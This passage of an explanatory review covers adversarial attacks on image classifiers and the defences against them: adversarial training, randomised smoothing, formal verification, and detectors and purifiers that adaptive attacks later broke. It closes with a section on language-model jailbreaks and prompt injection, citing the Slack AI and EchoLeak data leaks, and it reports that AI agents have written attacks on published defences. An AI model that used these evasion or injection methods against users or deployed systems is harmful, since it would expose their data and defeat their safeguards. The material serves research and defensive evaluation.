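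Better methods have reduced the loss of clean accuracy without eliminating it. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares several training methods on CIFAR-10. Of two methods from 2020, MMA had a clean accuracy of 85.5% and a robust accuracy of 37.2%, while AWP had 81.1% and 50.1%. The paper's own method reached 82.8% and 51.7%, better than AWP on both measures but less accurate than MMA on clean images. In Bunzel's collection, the CIFAR-10 network that loses the least clean accuracy under the ℓ∞ budget combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, and it is still 4.3 points less accurate than the best ordinary network. Theory does not rule out a robust classifier that loses almost no accuracy on photographs like these, but nobody has trained one.

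### Attacks that the training left out

All these robust accuracies apply to one distance measure and one budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, for example, no pixel can change by more than 8/255, so the network never trains on an attack that adds a single white dot to a black background.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests networks against an attacker who can change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph to any colour. Under this attack, nine RobustBench networks trained for ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budgets were only 3% to 12% accurate, while two networks trained on attacks that change a limited number of pixels were 35% and 58% accurate. On ImageNet, four ℓ∞-trained networks were 4% to 26% accurate when the attacker could change 50 of 50,176 pixels.

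Some protection carries over to other distances. The large ImageNet network of Wang and colleagues trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, but it also withstood attacks limited to an ℓ2 distance of 2 on 70.4% of images. This is not very surprising, because shifting all 150,528 brightness values by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, so the training included changes three times as large, though more evenly spread. Robustness fell to 46.7% for the ℓ1 distance, the sum of all the changes, which lets an attacker concentrate them on fewer pixels. Architecture also matters. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, improved robustness to both trained and untrained distances by changing how a transformer first processes the image.

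Rotations also lie outside the budget, because turning a photograph by a few degrees can move a pixel from the dark side of an edge to the bright side. The pixel's value can change by 100 steps or more, although a person sees the same animal. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2019) let an attacker choose the worst rotation of up to 30 degrees and a shift of a few pixels. Accuracy fell below 10% for both an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and an ℓ∞-trained one.

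Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found that standard adversarial training also gave very limited protection against stickers on stop signs and printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition. Training on images with an adversarial rectangle pasted over them worked much better. A developer can therefore train for an expected attack, but real attackers don't have to reveal which attack they will use. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, recounts that Dai and colleagues tested 16 networks against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. When they counted only the most damaging attack, accuracy was worse than random guessing.

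Adversarial training also guarantees little about how a network classifies images far from any training photograph. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet networks confidently put in different classes, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two classes. The four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be 50%, because on every picture one of the two networks matched the person's choice and the other didn't.

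The more informative figures come from 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relationship between robust accuracy and agreement with people.

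## What can be proved about a network's behaviour under attack?

Unlike adversarial training, a certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated distance alters the network's classification of a particular image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy measured with attacks.

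### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with classifiers of any design and size. It takes an existing classifier, called the base classifier, and lets it vote:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. The noise shifts every brightness value by an independent amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Run the base classifier on all the copies and return the most common answer, A.
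3. Classify a fresh batch of noisy copies. From the counts, calculate a lower limit pA on the probability that the base classifier answers A, and an upper limit pB on the probability of any other class.
4. Calculate how far an attacker could move the image without changing the winner.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winner stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 length below

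R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity has probability p of falling below its mean plus Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33.

Suppose σ = 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Then R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour photograph, each value can change by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, less than one of the 255 brightness steps. If the attacker spreads it evenly over only 100 values, each can change by about 30 steps.

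The proof relies on finding the base classifier that a given change would harm most, among all those that answer A on 99% of the noisy copies. This worst-case classifier has a flat boundary, at right angles to the attacker's change and 2.33σ from the image. Moving the image by 0.5 brings it one standard deviation closer to the boundary, and A still gets at least 91% of the votes. After a move of 1.0 it gets at least 63%, and at 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to 50%. Since a classifier with a flat boundary fails just beyond R, nobody can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

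### More copies, more noise and better denoising

Nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the certificate is based on a sample and has a small chance of being wrong. If the developer accepts a 0.1% chance of error, establishing that pA is at least 0.99 takes 688 noisy copies, even if the base classifier gives the same answer for all of them. The radius R is then 2.3σ. With 100,000 copies, all given the same answer, the lower limit on pA rises to 0.99993 and R to 3.8σ. The radius therefore grows very slowly with the number of copies.

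Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image, where an ordinary classifier needs one. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses a linear approximation of the network near the image to calculate the effect of the noise, which makes certification nearly ten times as fast. Even at that speed, certifying every image from a camera that delivers many a second takes a lot of computation.

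More noise also enlarges the radius, as long as the base classifier can still recognise the picture, but it lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier had a clean accuracy of 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, partly solved this problem with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. It cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary photograph classifier labels it. Cohen and colleagues' proof holds for any base classifier, including this combination. Without retraining either model, Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, which was 14 percentage points above the previous best.

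*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) finds that additional denoising steps can lower clean accuracy, because they add randomness of their own. Training can also achieve much of the same gain as denoising. On handwritten digits, with σ = 0.25, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that a ready-made diffusion model raised certified accuracy at a distance of 0.75 from 69.0% to 90.2%, while a training method designed for smoothing reached 96.9% without a denoiser. At a distance of 1.0, which is 4σ, all these methods scored zero, because even 100,000 unanimous copies could not have certified that distance.

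### Why noise helps little against ℓ∞ attacks

Changing all d values of an input by ε moves it an ℓ2 distance of ε√d, so a smoothing certificate with ℓ2 radius R covers an ℓ∞ distance of only R/√d, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) points out. The radius of 1.16 amounts to about 5 brightness steps per value on a CIFAR-10 photograph but less than 1 on a larger ImageNet photograph. Covering the common ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require an R of 6.1. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, σ would have to be at least 1.6, so the typical noise in each value would exceed the difference between black and white.

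Changing the kind of noise does not solve the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, while the limit for noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball shrinks faster, as 1/d. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for any certificate that uses only the probability of a correct answer under noise. Using more information about the base classifier can enlarge the radius, but one method that does this is 100 times slower.

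These limits are less severe if the noise can grow with the image. Cohen and colleagues note that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. Doubling an image's width and height gives four pixels for every original one, and averaging each group of four halves the noise. The developer can then double σ, which doubles R. But √d also doubles, so the certified ℓ∞ distance stays the same. It shrinks if the extra pixels carry fine detail that the classifier needs, because averaging destroys that detail.

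*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes an upper limit on the ℓ2 radius that, for normally distributed noise, is about 5σ in any dimension d. The limit is easy to misread because it contains a factor of 5/√d, which seems to show that even the ℓ2 radius must shrink as d grows. But this factor multiplies the typical length of the noise, which is about σ√d, so the dimension cancels out.

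### Networks that cannot stretch a change

The product of the stretching factors of AlexNet's layers was far too large to prove anything. A designer can instead build every layer with a factor of at most 1, so that the whole network cannot stretch a change. If a two-class network of this kind switches its answer at a score of zero and gives an input a score of 0.4, no change to that input with an ℓ2 length below 0.4 can alter the answer. The certificate is exact and takes a single pass through the network to compute.

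The restriction makes such networks hard to train well. Hu and colleagues use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length, and shift parts of the signal sideways to combine information from neighbouring pixels. This let them train networks with up to two billion weights, and certified accuracy kept rising with size. Earlier networks of this type mostly had fewer than 32 million weights.

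### Checking every case

Formal verification means trying to prove that no permitted input changes a trained network's answer. The simplest method starts with the range of each input value, calculates the range of each hidden unit layer by layer, and continues to the final scores. If the correct class's lowest possible score exceeds every other class's highest, the proof is complete.

The ranges are often too wide because the calculation does not track which values can occur together. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its score is 1.5 minus the sum of the two units, and the answer changes if the score drops below zero. Each unit can reach 1, so the calculation gives a lowest possible score of −0.5 and cannot rule out a change. But the two units are never positive together. If the verifier treats x ≥ 0 and x < 0 separately, one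 unit is zero in each case, so the lowest score is 0.5 and the answer cannot change.

Complete verifiers, which always reach an answer given enough time, split problems in this way until they have proved every case or found a counterexample. Each hidden unit that could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers recompute the bounds after every split to rule out as many cases as possible, but the search tree still grows exponentially, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains.

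There is a deeper reason to expect this. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) recalls a proof that exact checking is NP-complete for networks whose units replace negative numbers with zero. The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables meets a set of conditions, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the hidden unit

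max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

is 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. Other units rule out values between 0 and 1. An input that passes all these checks exists only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and on thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. This concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier to check.

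### What size of network can verifiers handle?

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports how 13 tools performed. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, by a proof or a counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The table shows some of the winner's results.

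| Network | Weights | Input values | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

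The previous year's competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), already included VGG-16 as its largest network. The perfect score on VGG-16 is less impressive than it looks, because it covers only 18 problems, some of which allowed changes to just one pixel. The small transformers were harder to verify even with a perturbation budget of 1/255, partly because they contain more complicated non-linear steps. For the transformers and both kinds of ResNet, the benchmark organisers had also removed images that a simple method could certify, so the percentages understate how well the tools would do on ordinary test images.

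Verifiers can make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer in the main track that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although the winner gave only one such answer. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the benchmark had mostly left out images with known attacks, so it would rarely expose a tool that wrongly declared a network robust. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers run networks with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof of its positive verdicts.

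### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for tight bounds as well as correct answers. The CIFAR-10 results for ℓ∞ budgets in this table come from networks trained this way and then checked with α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images.

| Dataset | Distance | Source | Certified accuracy (clean accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ℓ2 0.14 | Hu and colleagues | 41.2% (57.0%) |
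| ImageNet | ℓ2 0.5 | Cohen and colleagues | 49% (67%) |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 0.5 | Carlini and colleagues | 71% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 1 | Cohen and colleagues | 37% (57%) |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 1 | Hu and colleagues | 22.4% (41.0%) |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.14 | Hu and colleagues | 81.7% (92.7%) |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.42 | Hu and colleagues | 55.8% (92.7%) |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | Ladner and colleagues | 66.0% (83.5%) |
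| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | Ladner and colleagues | 35.5% (57.2%) |

Smoothing's results on ImageNet are much better than even the 2026 results for networks that cannot amplify a change to their input. But smoothing needs thousands of passes through the network for each image, and there is a small chance that a certificate is false.

For perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of 35.5% is less than half the 75.3% that the best adversarially trained network achieved under attack. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.3% of the images, so the certified network's true robust accuracy is at most about 37%, and weak proofs explain little of the gap. Training for tight bounds produced a network that is easy to verify but not very robust. The adversarially trained network may well be more robust, but nobody has proved it.

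Time is a bigger problem at 2/255. A wider version of the network had a certified accuracy of only 60.3%, but the verifier timed out on 14.3% of the images, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Its true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%. The range for the narrower network is 66.0% to 72.6%, so either network could be the more robust one.

### Outside the certificate

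Brightening a whole ImageNet photograph by one step out of 255 is an ℓ2 change of about 1.5, which is outside the radius of 1.16 in the earlier example. Turning one black pixel white also exceeds that radius. The classifier may well handle both changes, but the certificate doesn't cover them, and stickers and rotations are usually even further outside the radius. The certificate also applies only to the network as trained, so protection against poisoned training data needs a different kind of proof.

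Verifiers can also check other kinds of change if someone can describe them mathematically. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a camera moving in a room, and the best tools settled 99 of 100. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

A certificate also does not show that the answer is right. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has an unlimited certified radius. Researchers can leave wrong answers out of the certified accuracy because they know the labels of the test images, but a system in use has no labels to check against, and its wrong answers can come with certificates too.

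The system calculates the certified radius around the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the change is smaller than that radius, the original image would have got the same answer. But an attacker who ignores the assumed limit on the size of the change can move the image far into the wrong class's region, where the wrong answer gets a large certified radius.

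## Why have most other defences against evasion failed?

Adversarial training and certificates both reduce accuracy and require a lot of computation, so researchers have kept looking for defences with smaller drawbacks. Some try to detect altered images and reject them. Others clean every image before classifying it, or rebuild the network so that the usual attacks stop working. Most worked well in the papers that introduced them but poorly against attacks later designed for them.

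### Ten detectors

Altered images are hard to detect, even though detection looks easier than correct classification because a detector only has to flag that something is odd. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. A better attack showed that six of the ten were much weaker than believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector existed. One detector, which monitored a network's inner layers, had caught 99% of images altered by simple attacks. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the images altered by the better attack and rejected 28% of ordinary images.

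An attacker who knows the detector can target it together with the classifier. Carlini and Wagner merged the two into a single classifier with an extra class, "altered", which it outputs whenever the detector would flag the input. An attack that makes this merged classifier output "dog" therefore also evades the detector. One detector for handwritten digits caught 98% of attacks designed without knowledge of it, but attacks on the merged classifier succeeded every time. The average ℓ2 length of the changes rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Keeping the detector's weights secret hardly helped. An attacker who trained a copy of a closely related detector on different data evaded the original 98% of the time.

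Several detectors relied on a quirk of the test data rather than a property of adversarial examples. In images of handwritten digits, for example, the border pixels are almost always black, and ordinary attacks brighten them slightly. One detector relied on this without its designers realising. It could not distinguish adversarial colour photographs from clean ones, and even with digits, an attacker can evade it by leaving the border unchanged.

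The detector that resisted longest switched off random units in the network and measured how much the answer varied. It still caught the first attack designed for it 60% of the time. Carlini and Wagner traced this to a badly scaled loss, which gave the attack's search little guidance, and beat the detector with a different loss. None of the ten detectors forced an attacker to make visible changes to CIFAR-10 photographs.

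### Useless gradients

PGD and similar attacks find harmful changes by following the gradient. A defence can therefore defeat them by making the gradient useless (gradient masking), even if all the harmful changes would still work.

Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives it. A very small change to a value almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. PGD has no direction to move in, so it stays at its random starting point and fails, and the defence appears almost perfectly robust.

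Rounding does not protect the weighted sum that separated cats from dogs, with its 3,072 weights of 0.02 or −0.02, from an attacker with a budget of 8 steps. The attacker ignores the rounding, computes the gradient of the classifier behind it, and moves every value by 8 steps in the direction that pushes the score towards "dog". About half the values cross a rounding threshold, and each of those changes by 16 steps. The total effect on the score is therefore about 1.93, the same as without the defence, and the classifier still labels the cat a dog.

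Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine came with claims of robustness against white-box attacks, but no proofs. Seven depended on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. They used three techniques:

- If a step has no useful gradient, the attack runs the real step forwards but substitutes a similar, smooth step when it computes the gradient.
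- If the defence is random, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws, as attackers do for printed patterns that have to work from many angles.
- If the defence cleans the image through a long chain of computations, the gradient can shrink to nothing or explode. The attack then searches only among images that the cleaning would leave unchanged.

One of the broken defences randomly resized each image and added a random border. An attack that averaged over a sample of these random choices reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero, although its designers had called an attack over all of them "computationally impossible". The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one's robustness below what had been claimed.

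They also listed five warning signs of gradient masking. A one-step attack may do better than one with many steps, or a black-box attack better than a white-box one. Random search may find adversarial examples that the gradient misses. An attack may fail even with an unlimited budget, or a much larger budget may not help it. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can mask its gradients without showing these signs.

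### Thirteen defences with better tests

By 2020 almost every paper on a new defence included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and got around all of them with known techniques. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, or had stopped the attack after too few steps.

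One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. By design, a tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the loss jumps and the gradient is valid only in a tiny area. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence by estimating the general slope of the loss from 20,000 random points around the image.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. PixelDefend cleans the image with an image generator. The error-correcting defence combines many networks trained on different two-way splits of the classes.

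| Defence | Tested by | Claimed robust accuracy | After an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Athalye and colleagues | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | under 5% |

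Adversarial training alone gave a robust accuracy of nearly 50% at the time, so two of these defences lowered that accuracy. Masked gradients also make it harder for the attack used in training to find the network's weak points.

Despite these results, Tramèr and colleagues say that some version of the underlying ideas may improve robustness, but that nobody should believe it does without a strong adaptive test. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences accepted that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

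### A good detector implies a good classifier

One of the thirteen was a detector based on the idea that random noise changes the scores of an altered image more than those of an ordinary one. Its designers claimed it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered images until their scores, even under noise, resembled those of an ordinary photograph from another class. The detector caught none of these images.

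A year later, Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a general reason to distrust such claims. Suppose a detector is robust at distance ε around an image x. It accepts x and labels it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. We can turn this detector into a classifier that never rejects anything:

1. Run the detector on the image received, x̂. If it accepts x̂, return its label.
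2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.

If the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂, the search must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find another image first, but that image is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε of x and the detector labels it correctly. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2.

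Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender writes every 0 as 000 and every 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, again with no limit on computation.

Researchers can therefore check claims about detectors against results for classifiers, which have been tested more thoroughly. One CIFAR-10 detector supposedly achieved a robust accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier achieved 30%. Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr checked, 12 implied a classifier far better than any known. Either their designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification, or the attacks they used for testing were too weak. Certified defences, whose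 figures come with proofs, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at twice that distance, 8/255.

The theorem still allows for good detectors. The search in step 2 is impractical because even a small photograph has too many neighbours to check, so an efficient detector could exist even if no efficient classifier did. Tramèr doubts that this gap helps much, because robust classifiers today seem to be limited by the amount of training data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. The proof also requires a true distance, which the usual measure of a sticker's size is not. Finally, the theorem concerns the worst case, so a detector that catches careless attackers can still be useful.

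### Cleaning the image first

Input purification is meant to remove the attacker's changes before the classifier receives the image. The best-known recent version, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. DiffPure has no proof of robustness, unlike randomised smoothing, which can use the same kind of model.

DiffPure's designers reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. This was difficult to test properly because computing the gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes an impractical amount of memory. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most tests of such defences had used an approximate gradient instead. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) describes three later evaluations of DiffPure. Two of them, one of which used the full gradient and averaged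 over the noise, found robust accuracies of 46.84% and 45.83%. The third fixed the noise and revealed it to the attacker, which lowered the figure to 16.8%.

Liu and Wei also found that purification does not bring the altered image closer to the original, contrary to what its designers had assumed. In one test on CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance to the original rose from 1.08 to 3.64 after cleaning. The outcome depends about 170 times more on the random noise than on small differences in the input, so a gradient computed for one draw of the noise is a poor guide to the next. Averaging over draws does not fully solve this, so part of the measured robustness is gradient masking.

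The rest of the robustness is real. With the noise held fixed, the model compressed a group of similar images from a radius of about 1.00 to 0.24, and this shrinks the attacker's change too. Models that compressed images more were also more robust.

The relevant figure depends on the threat model. If a defender draws new noise for every image and keeps it secret, and the attacker gets only one try, the figure is closer to 46% than to 16.8%. An attacker who can resubmit the same image until the noise is favourable will do better. Tramèr and colleagues found that one random defence misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so anyone could beat it by resubmitting an image until it was misclassified.

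DiffBreak, a different kind of attack, does more damage. It makes broad, smooth changes that resemble natural variation in images, which a denoiser tends to leave in place. It limits these changes by how similar the image looks instead of by the usual distances. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced the robust accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0%. The paper's own purifier held up substantially better, but only its designers have tested it so far. According to Talluri, earlier purifiers failed even with a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

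### An ensemble of resolutions

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a more ambitious defence, inspired partly by the small movements of the human eye. The network receives the same photograph at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, each with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Its intermediate layers also classify the image, because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers classifying it correctly. A rule called CrossMax adjusts the layers' scores so that no single layer can dominate, then gives each class, for example, its third-highest score across the layers.

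They reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without any adversarial training. Adding it raised these to about 78% and 51%, which would have been records. Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, which supported the claim because this often happens with robust networks.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used the published code to train the version of the defence without adversarial training. They then strengthened their attack step by step.

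| Attack, budget 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging, another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The biggest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average. CrossMax uses the third-highest score across layers, and as the attacker changes the image, a different layer may supply that score, which abruptly changes the gradient's direction. A plain average has no such jumps, and images that fool the averaged copy usually also fool the real defence. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images, so each figure could be off by several points, but that cannot explain a fall of 50 points. They did not test the adversarially trained version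 because nobody had released it.

Zhang and colleagues' first report contained a mistake, which Fort found. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the allowed change from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image, so the final changes were up to ten times too large. The corrected attack is weaker but still breaks the defence. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

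### How researchers test defences now

AutoAttack has made published figures much more reliable. Talluri recounts that its creators re-evaluated more than 50 defended networks in 2020 and found that robust accuracy was lower than published in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. But its attacks are fixed in advance and can fail against defences with randomness or jumpy gradients, as they did against the ensemble. Talluri also describes a newer attack, stronger than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defences, that counters a type of masking in which one part of the loss overwhelms another.

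Researchers can also test the attack itself. Zhang and colleagues used a method that retrains the last layer of a defended network so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An attack that can't find these examples is too weak to support any claim of robustness. The attack used in the ensemble's original evaluation found them for only 60% of the images.

Watching how an attack progresses is less conclusive. Durgule compared two adversarially trained networks whose loss rose in almost the same way over 20 steps of PGD, yet at a budget of 0.2 one had a robust accuracy of 8.35% and the other 68.24%. The contrast is partly an artefact, because the loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks were about equally robust (73.0% and 75.3%). The direction of the gradient is more informative. At the first step it was much steadier for the network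 with the 8.35% accuracy, so a steady gradient is not evidence of robustness at larger budgets. The study covers one small network and one set of clothing pictures.

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own. They had fixed procedures in mind, but an AI agent can read a defence's paper and code, then write a new attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents this task in *AutoAdvExBench*, using 51 real implementations of defences and 24 rewritten as clean teaching exercises. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The best agent on the real implementations broke 21% of them.

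Messy research code was probably a large part of the difficulty. The researchers could not get the code for most of the published defences they tried to run within a few hours, so they left these out. Giving the agents the published attack on a defence did not help them much. The agents used models from early 2025, which are far behind today's, so their success rates are best read as a lower limit on what agents can do now. The task suits automation because a program can check every claimed success by running the defence on the altered images.

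### The attacker moves second

A defender has to settle on a method, which an attacker can then study for as long as necessary. Athalye and colleagues point out that the burden of proof is also unequal, because one working attack is enough to break a defence, while the defender has to show that none exists. Among defences without a proof, adversarial training is the main one that has survived this kind of scrutiny. Similar failures occur beyond images, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports breaks of twelve defences for language models.

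The people who broke these defences were specialists with the code, the weights and plenty of time. Most criminals have none of these, and the phishers who blurred logos did not compute a gradient. A defence that takes an expert a week to break may well protect a system that is worth less than that week's work. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences against black-box attackers of varying strength, to see whether defences that fail against a fully informed attacker still help against a weaker one.

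Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds of computing time instead of one. The expert effort needed to design an attack is a more serious obstacle, but it is needed only once per defence. They published the code for all their attacks, so anyone who can run a program can use it.

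## Why do language models still act on manipulated inputs?

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It writes by adding each prediction to the sequence and predicting again. Developers train chatbots further to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Many models also work as agents, which can read web pages and emails, edit files and send messages. An attacker who manipulates an agent's input can therefore cause a harmful action as well as a wrong answer.

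### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

*The Attacker Moves Second* distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose wishes the attack goes against. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get output that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user by placing instructions, as text or images, in material that the model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them. OpenAI uses "prompt injection" more broadly, to cover both attacks placed in outside material ("indirect") and a user's attempts to override the developer's instructions ("direct").

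Indirect injections have worked on commercial products. In 2024, PromptArmor showed that a message in a public Slack channel could make Slack's AI assistant leak data from private channels (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*). EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let attackers extract data without any action by the user (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

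### What changes when the input is text

Attackers have a harder time searching for harmful inputs in text than in images. A pixel's value can change slightly, such as from 100 to 101, but a token can only be replaced with another token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token sequences.

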